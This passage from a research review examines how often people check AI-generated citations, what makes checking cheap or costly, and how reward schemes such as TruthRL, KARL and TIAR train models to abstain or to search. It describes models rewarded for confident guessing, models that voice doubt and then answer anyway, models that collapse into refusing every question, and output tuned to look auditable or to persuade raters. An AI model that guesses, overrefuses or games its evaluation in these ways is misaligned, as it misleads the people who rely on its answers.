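| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard maze | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents a maze instead of one cent, hard maze | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

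The estimates come from a statistical model, and their scale suggests they are log odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. In an easy maze, where people could find the exit themselves, the path made no clear difference. The interval for medium mazes is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following them is hard work. In a small extra test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

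People also accepted lower pay for an easier check. When they could choose between tasks at different rates of pay, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions.

So people checked more when checking took less effort and when more money depended on the answer, as the rule predicts for c and L. The AI's accuracy stayed at 80%, so the studies don't show how p affects checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that their explanations were perfect and the stakes low. The perfect explanations matter more for fabrication. A wrong path visibly crossed a wall, but an invented reference to a page of council minutes looks exactly like a genuine one, so the reader still has to find the minutes.

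In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that how faithfully it describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and ask whether people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five tests where the explanation allowed verification, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three they also did better, but they did equally well when given only the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

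Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, which may make the match look closer than it is. Still, the distinction is plausible. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review fake doesn't show whether it is fake, while a passage from a trusted source can quickly settle a factual question. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Even in a maze, where a path that reaches the exit proves that there is a way out, a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

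### How often readers open the sources

Web browsing data are the best evidence of ordinary behaviour. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) followed 900 American adults through March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with links to sources. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages and ended their browsing session in 26%, compared with 15% and 16% on pages without a summary.

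The low figure does not prove that readers were careless. If opening and reading a source takes 30 seconds, and the reader values an hour at $30, the check costs 25 cents. At p = 5%, checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $5, and in many searches less than that is at stake. The figure may also understate how often people checked, because the team counted only the first three cited links, and some people who clicked on an ordinary result may have been checking the summary.

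In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The task gave students a reason to check. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students moved the cursor over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above four out of five. The sample was small, and students may have felt able to judge answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, from what they already knew.

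Interviews with users of AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. One had fallen out of the habit of checking until an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Older experiments cited in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) similarly found that people who had seen an automated aid make a mistake checked its advice more. But readers can learn only from the errors they notice. Someone who checks only that links work, not whether the pages support the claims, will see few errors and conclude that errors are rare.

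### Professionals and rare errors

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out applicants with good mathematical ability from 44 résumés. One group had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another had one that was right about 75% of the time, and each group knew how accurate its AI was. The group with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé.

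The evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Collins expects the results on time and effort to hold up, but not the difference in accuracy, because the two groups received nearly identical descriptions of their AI and the result was barely significant. The group with the better AI would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters can learn little about mathematical ability from a résumé, so extra effort did not help them much in checking the AI's recommendations.

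Two other results concern professionals who were better than the AI at the task. Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a problem chosen because the model handled it badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo notes that they may have trusted the AI too much or had little at stake. Huang and colleagues give an example from a dataset of medical diagnoses. One clinician fully matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases alone and on 15 with AI, a difference that could easily be chance, and took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone fully matched the experts on 14.

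People may also miss errors they are trying to find. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research in which observers detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch goes on. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate AI output can therefore take more effort than checking less accurate output. For example, if five answers in a hundred are wrong and a checker catches 90% of the errors, five wrong answers in every 1,000 get through. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong but the checker's attention slips and they catch 40% of the errors, six get through. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for fabricated citations.

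The pay needed to keep checkers vigilant also rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to findings by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, this cost grows without limit. For example, if a perfect check takes $50 worth of effort and raises the chance of a correct result by p, the bonus for a correct result has to be at least $50/p to make checking worthwhile. That is $1,000 when p is 5% and $10,000 when p is 0.5%, and the employer has to pay it on almost every item, because almost every item is correct.

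### Whether checking can keep up

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same problem across the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. A widening range of work therefore becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify. They call this range the "runaway risk zone". A firm that uses such work unchecked keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk, so skipping the check can be the profitable choice.

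They argue that the number of people able to check work may even shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it when they are young, and AI is taking over those parts. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that the paper cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Meanwhile, experienced people are recording judgements that firms can use to train replacements.

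Catalini and colleagues call using AI as the checker a tempting shortcut, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors, and the user will have two approvals to rely on. Earlier tests found that AI verifiers tended to accept answers resembling their own.

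The argument is a theoretical model, and its main empirical support is that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, were ones where people can check the output in seconds. The most serious objection is that verification may be getting easier as well. In *LLM verification*, which appeared shortly before the paper, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) suggests that language models may be better at checking work than at writing it, and predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several models have confirmed their facts and logic. Mathematicians already do something similar with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. On this view, AI will save the most effort where checking now takes the most. The automatic judge in the HalluHard test is some evidence for this, because it did for cents the work that took two students hours.

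AI checkers can also help even if they have blind spots. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when an AI audits human work, its errors are mostly unrelated to the person's lapses of attention, so the pair catches more than either would alone. This supports using an AI to catch what a tired reader misses, but the argument doesn't apply to an AI checking another AI.

The objection holds for claims whose evidence a machine can reach. Cunningham distinguishes between qualities that a reader can judge from the document itself and facts about the outside world, which remain hard to verify. A model can easily compare a brief with a database of opinions. It can't read a letter that nobody has scanned, and agreement among three models on a checklist item would not change that. The number of undetected errors also falls only if the error rate falls faster than output grows.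 In *Flow-by-Flow*'s example, a review agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate still approves 50% more harmful ones.

### Designs that make checking cheaper

Under the rule, cutting the cost of a check from $50 to $20 lowers the threshold from 2.5% to 1%, so the reader who had stopped checking the 2% model would start again. Cachon says more generally in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes.

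One option is to show readers the relevant part of the source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees mock-ups of chatbots, including one where clicking a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the cited page. This comes close to the highlighted path in the maze, provided that software copies the excerpt from the page and the model doesn't write it. The interviews recorded people's opinions of the designs, not whether they caught more errors. An excerpt can also mislead by omitting something important, such as the reversal that Westlaw's tool missed in *Doo v. Packwood*.

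Another option is to show the evidence before the answer, so that readers don't settle on the answer first. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way for food scientists. It retrieves evidence from a database of facts taken from more than 155,000 papers and shows users a summary before the chatbot's reply. Users can then trace each fact to its source sentence, correct a bad search and run the question again.

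The team had first watched five people use an ordinary chat window beside tables of evidence, with errors deliberately added. People tended to stick with the answer they had read and to trust the tables because they looked orderly. Some failures were visible only as missing information. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system searched for gout but not spinach, and a row was missing from the table. Six people with food-science experience then tried the new design, and some traced errors back to the evidence or to a bad search. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show that they caught more errors than they would have without it. It did find that users had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the retrieved evidence if they didn't already know it.

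Slowing readers down has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before seeing the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they did best with the versions of the system they liked and trusted least. A company that wants satisfied users has little reason to choose those versions.

Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, propose reporting how much work it takes to verify a text alongside the text's accuracy. They divide this work into making the text checkable, doing the checks, and establishing that the checks are reliable. In their example, which uses made-up numbers, an AI agent reports that a new method scores 58.1 on a test where the old one scored 52.3. Rerunning the new method takes about 40 minutes of computing and confirms the 58.1. But the two scores come from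 different versions of the test, which a reader could see in about three seconds if the report listed the versions side by side. Nobody has tested the proposal on readers, and Qian and Ge warn that a system may learn to produce output that looks easy to audit without becoming more truthful.

Readers could also check only the claims most likely to be wrong. Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 90 are common knowledge and always right, while ten are niche facts and wrong 20% of the time. A reader who knows only the average error rate of 2% skips every $50 check and loses $4,000 to errors. A reader who can tell which ten are doubtful checks them for $500 and avoids that loss. But niche facts are also the most likely to need the specialist. Checking all ten at $1,500 each would cost $15,000,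 so the reader would do better to leave them out or take the risk.

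## Training models to say they do not know

A reader who doesn't have the time or means to check a doubtful claim would often be better off if the model had declined to make it. Models often don't decline, partly because of how developers score them.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 10% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, answering earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. Subtracting a point for every response that isn't correct makes no difference, because an abstention then loses the same point as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove in general that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has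 a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

### The break-even point

Guessing stops paying when errors cost more than abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs k points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

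p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's designer pick a confidence threshold t, set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), and state both in the question. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, also took marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to established benchmarks, because a few separate tests of hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

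Stating the threshold also makes the comparison fairer. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, so one model could be the best at every level. If the penalty is hidden, models that guess more often win when it is low but lose to more cautious ones when it is high.

### Whether the penalty should rise with the cost of checking

Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for an error should ideally match the harm it is likely to do. They consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. But a rough calculation shows how the effort of checking would affect the penalty.

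Let V be the value of a correct answer to its reader, L the loss from relying on a wrong one, and c the cost of a perfect check. A reader who checks gains V − c if the answer is right and loses c if it is wrong, so the answer is worth having when p is above c/V. A reader who relies on it unchecked gains V or loses L, so p has to be above L/(V + L). Since the reader can choose either course,

break-even confidence = the smaller of c/V and L/(V + L)

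Suppose V is $100 and L is $2,000. If a check costs $5, a guess is worth having when it has at least a 5% chance of being right, so k should be about 0.05. If a check costs $50, the threshold is 50% and k should be 1. Once a check costs more than about $95, the reader is better off skipping it, and the threshold stays at 95%, with k at 20.

On this reasoning, k should rise with how hard a claim is to check, up to a ceiling set by the harm a false claim would do. A guessed court citation can be a useful lead for someone with a case-law database open, but a guessed archive reference is worth little to someone who would have to travel to check it. Readers who could check but won't, like most people who see an AI summary above their search results, also need a model trained with k at its ceiling.

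A high penalty makes a model withhold answers that are probably right. With a 95% threshold, it withholds even those that are right nine times out of ten. Developers also can't know V, L and c for every user. Both problems are reasons to let each application set its own threshold, but the most common training method makes that difficult.

### How TruthRL works

That method is a ternary reward, usually with k set at 1. The best-known version is TruthRL, first released in September 2025 and described by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*. Training repeats these steps:

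1. The model writes a group of answers to a question whose correct answer is known.
2. A verifier compares each answer with the known one and labels it correct, wrong or an abstention.
3. Correct answers get +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
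5. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further penalty, called the anchor, discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct, one is an abstention and five are wrong. A binary reward of +1 or −1 treats the abstention as an error, and the group's average is −0.5. A ternary reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the group's new average of −0.375.

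| Answers | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.60 |
| 1 abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.44 |
| 5 wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |

The abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold for k = 1. In the example, training encourages the model to abstain even though it found the right answer twice. This is an exception to Wei and colleagues' description of any group with a correct answer as one that discourages abstention.

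Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. They tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four sets.

| Model and setting | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
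| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers in every row and almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward removed roughly two thirds or more of the errors, mostly by turning them into abstentions. When Llama answered from memory, its error rate fell by 32.6 points and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

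The result most relevant to niche facts comes from CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. When given documents, the trained Llama abstained on 84.5% of these questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers to nearly all of these questions.

Wei and colleagues' main score is accuracy minus the error rate, so a model that always abstains scores zero. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, the trained models scored between −7.7 and −0.6, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces models that always abstain.

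### When the model stops answering altogether

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama with a ternary reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on every one. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The paper calls this the "abstention trap".

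They attribute the trap to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which dominate early in training. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage however small its reward, as long as errors receive less. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find correct answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that the anchor can fail to pull the model back. Let a be the probability that the model answers at all. In their analysis, both the reward's push on this probability and the anchor's pull are multiplied by a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, so both weaken together as the model nearly stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

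The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of questions it could mostly answer and questions it mostly couldn't. On 500 separate questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering stayed at 100%. A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, but began answering again after about 6,000 more.

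This kind of collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet that condition, and suggest that TruthRL's training data may not have met it. A training set full of niche facts would easily meet it, and so would a high k. Training on many unknown facts with a heavy penalty is the most direct way to teach a model caution about facts that take a lot of work to check, but it is therefore also likely to make the model stop answering.

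A high penalty k for wrong answers may not have the intended effect. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether k is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty out. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Once answers become this rare, training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose k = 9 to set that threshold at 90%.

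### Two remedies

KARL, released in April 2026, changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. An abstention gets −1, the same as an error, if any answer in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. In the earlier group of eight, which had two correct answers, KARL would penalise the abstention that TruthRL encourages.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a correct answer therefore have no effect and can't push the model towards abstaining. The other half of the questions use KARL's own reward, as do all questions in the second stage. The mixture matters because a model trained only on the simple reward in the first stage stopped abstaining entirely, leaving no abstentions for the second stage to reinforce.

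On NaturalQuestions, Llama was right 38.7% of the time and wrong 55.3% of the time before training. Training with the ternary reward changed this to 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, and training with KARL to 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. KARL's accuracy was 7.8 points higher than the ternary reward's, but its error rate was also 5.2 points higher. KARL's result is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a correct one. That is probably true for claims that are easy to check, but for an archive reference the more cautious model may be preferable. KARL's rule also pushes the model to answer a question that it gets right only once in eight tries, which is more acceptable in a quiz than in a legal brief.

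*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) makes a smaller change. It adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In the group of eight, s is 2/7, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.44 to 0.87. If all the attempts had been correct, the advantage would have fallen by 1. The adjustment comes after the averaging, so it doesn't distort the advantages of the other answers.

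Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench, which mixes questions a model should answer with ones it should decline. TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 question sets, in a single training run. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would win at least 17 sets by luck more than a third of the time. The abstract also reports the best scores in five of six categories, but the detailed results for Llama show TIAR best or joint best in only two. These results give little evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL.

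### The abstention reward as a dial

Another way to change a model's caution is to vary the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer gets +1, an error −1 and an abstention r, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) tested four values of r on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

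| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be chance, though smaller differences could be, because the test had only about 100 questions. The same setting had very different effects on the two models, so a developer would have to find the right value separately for each.

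For other models, changing the reward for abstaining has little effect on how often they answer. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with TruthRL on three question sets, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu's team that sets the abstention reward at 2t − 1, where t is a risk level the user states. By the formula above, this puts the break-even confidence at exactly t, but the TruthRL results give reason to doubt that a trained model would follow it closely.

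Jha and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can't encourage a response that a model never produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite originally abstained 0.03% of the time, and training with the reward alone left that rate at zero. When they showed the model examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems. Errors fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

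Refusal examples alone may not be enough to teach models to say they do not know, at least for models that search. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the refusal rate stayed between about 11% and 13% as the share of refusal examples rose from 10% to 30%.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer during training and report its confidence. The application then hides any answer whose confidence is below a threshold set for that application. A lawyer's tool could require 95% and a trivia app 50%, and both could use the same model without retraining.

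The score has to make honest reports pay. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the reported confidence, then

score = α × Y + 1 − (Y − r)²

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The average penalty from the squared term is 0.21 if the model reports 30% and 0.57 if it reports 90%. The honest report of 30% has the lowest average penalty.

Without the first term, though, the model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence, which carries no penalty. Che and colleagues show that when the weight α is above 1, a more accurate answer always earns a higher reward. They report that Damani's team had earlier trained models on a similar combination of correctness and reported confidence.

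In Che's experiment with the 1.5B model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues did not test whether the model could state it in words. They cite evidence that confidence expressed in words reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

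Zhang and colleagues train a model only to be accurate, then add a separate filter that estimates whether each answer is right. To compare this fairly with TruthRL, they had both systems answer the same share of questions. Otherwise, a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy would look more reliable than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, even though the second might be just as accurate on the 5% it is surest about.

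When both models answered the same share of questions, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 26.0% for the accuracy-trained model with its filter. Across all three abstention rewards, the filter did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The filter's advantage is small, but its threshold can be changed at any time.

They also found that TruthRL beats a filter on the original model because its training made its answers more accurate. The two were about equally good at choosing when to abstain. Of the answers a good filter withheld, 84.6% would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% of those TruthRL withheld. Much of the apparent success of abstention training may therefore come from learning to answer better.

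### Reasoning training can undo abstention

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding only correct answers. According to the break-even argument, this should discourage models from abstaining, and in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that it does. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise or left out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it.

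Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A larger reasoning budget improved mathematics scores but generally worsened abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through its stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

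A study by Song, Shi and Zhao, cited in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining. Che and colleagues list "refusal erosion" among the problems Song's team encountered. *Answering the Unanswerable* adds that the models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. If so, the models had the information they needed to abstain, but training had taught them not to act on it.

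These results come from models of 2024 and 2025. HalluHard later found that reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more and DeepSeek's models less. Pan and colleagues tested some later commercial models on samples of AbstentionBench. On questions whose answers had changed since training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73% of those it should have declined, GPT-5.2 on 36% and Gemini 3 on 20%. On mathematics problems with missing information, the three rates were between 62% and 68%.

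### Whether abstention carries over to niche facts

TruthRL, KARL and TIAR train models on questions with known answers. Their value for niche facts depends on whether a model that learns caution on those questions is also cautious on questions for which nobody has an answer key.

Abstention carries over between sets of general questions. TruthRL trained only on CRAG, but errors also fell on the other three sets. On school mathematics problems, the trained Llama's error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and it abstained on only 2.7%. R-Tuning, an older method that teaches abstention by example, made the same model abstain on 91.3% of the mathematics problems after training on CRAG, although the model had solved 83% of all the problems before training.

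Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence about a specialist field. They trained on NaturalQuestions and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table again shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8 |
| Ternary reward | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 |
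| KARL | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |

Both methods reduced errors in a field their training had not covered. Accuracy fell by 17 to 18 points with the ternary reward but stayed about the same with KARL. These questions are specialist, but they are not niche. Before training with either method, Llama got more of them right than of the Google questions, so it must already have learned many biomedical facts of this kind.

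Even after abstention training, models get a larger share of their answers wrong on obscure subjects, although they abstain more often. Zhang and colleagues used PopQA, which includes many little-known people and works, and TriviaQA, a set of general trivia. With the standard ternary reward, the three models answered 20% to 43% of the PopQA questions, and 28% to 31% of those answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, they answered 73% to 90% and got 11% to 16% of those wrong.

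In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, YaJie Yin (2026) tried the test in an area without an answer key, training a model to refuse to act on an analysis whose evidence didn't support its causal claim. Training raised correct refusals from 25% to 100% of 40 items, and the model wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound claims. Training on examples alone reached the same 100%, so the study can't show that rewards added anything. The flaws were of a few standard types, such as confounding, in which a hidden third factor explains both the supposed cause and the effect. A model can learn to recognise a type of flaw, but it can't use a similar pattern to work out who designed a particular market hall.

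Yin's study also shows how hard it is to measure success without known answers. One comparison model was trained on deliberately scrambled examples. An automatic judge rated 56.2% of its responses correct, but two more careful rating sessions, which also used AI models, found 5% correct. No human expert confirmed any of the results.

None of these studies tests abstention on facts that take a specialist, an archive visit or a museum specimen to check. Their results may not carry over to such facts, since Fan's team found that models abstained less on real but obscure items than on invented ones.

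Such a test would be practical. If establishing one niche fact takes an hour, an answer key for 200 questions takes five weeks of full-time work. Even training might be feasible. TIAR used 656 questions, which would take about four months at that rate, although KARL used 19,200, which would take more than nine years. Once the answer key exists, software can check any number of attempts against it.

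Some filters work without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues tested one called semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is given the same question several times. It would have caught DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but it is much less likely to catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as placing Sand's schoolgirl diarist on Saipan.

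## Training models to search and to show their sources

A model that abstains avoids making a false claim but leaves the question unanswered. If the answer is written down somewhere, training the model to find it would help more. Such training can have three aims: finding evidence, deciding when a question needs a search, and presenting the evidence so that a person can check it quickly. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For example, a model can find the right answer but cite the wrong page for it, or accurately quote a page that contains an error.

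### Quotations for raters

Early work focused on training models to present evidence, because raters had no practical way to check what models wrote. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The browser saved each quotation with its page title and site, and the model wrote its answer from these quotations.

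Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its quotations. They judged whether each claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, then chose the better answer. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. At that rate, the 38,716 comparisons behind Wen's Chatbot Arena reward model would take about 6,500 hours, compared with roughly 32,000 hours to check every claim. The work is quicker because raters only decide whether a quotation supports a claim and don't have to research whether the claim is true.

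DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), searched Google for each question and supported its answer with a quotation from one of the results. While the model was quoting, software restricted it to text that appeared in the page, so it couldn't invent a passage, though it could still pick a misleading one. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. The quotation saved them from having to find the relevant passage themselves, as they would have had to with only a link.

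Raters judged the best model's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Answers to the forum questions were probably easier than average to support, because the researchers kept only questions whose top human answer included a link.

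GopherCite's training did not make it more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A document can support a claim and still be wrong, or be fiction. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on this test, but one of its answers, based on an unreliable source, was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for picking quotations that raters will find convincing, even if those quotations don't fairly represent the evidence.

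### How Search-R1 works

Later methods train the model to search by letting it practise on questions with known answers. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe one of the best known:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about the question.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two markers.
3. Software runs the query and inserts the top three passages into the text.
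4. The model reasons again, then either searches further or gives a final answer. There is a limit on the number of rounds.
5. A program compares the final answer with the known one. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

The reward does not depend on the queries, the passages or any citation. The training program skips the inserted passages when it adjusts the model, because the model didn't write them. When the program did not skip them, average accuracy was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

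The table shows the share of questions that versions of Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly.

| Question set | From memory | One search, no training | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (many little-known subjects) | 14.0% | 39.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA (combines facts from several pages) | 18.3% | 29.9% | 43.3% |
| MuSiQue (longer chains of facts) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 19.6% |
| Average of seven sets | 18.1% | 30.4% | 43.1% |

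On PopQA, most of the gain came from a single search. Training helped more when the model had to find one fact before it could search for the next. For a niche fact stated in one document, having that document in the index therefore matters more than how well the model searches. The index here was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

### Learning when to search

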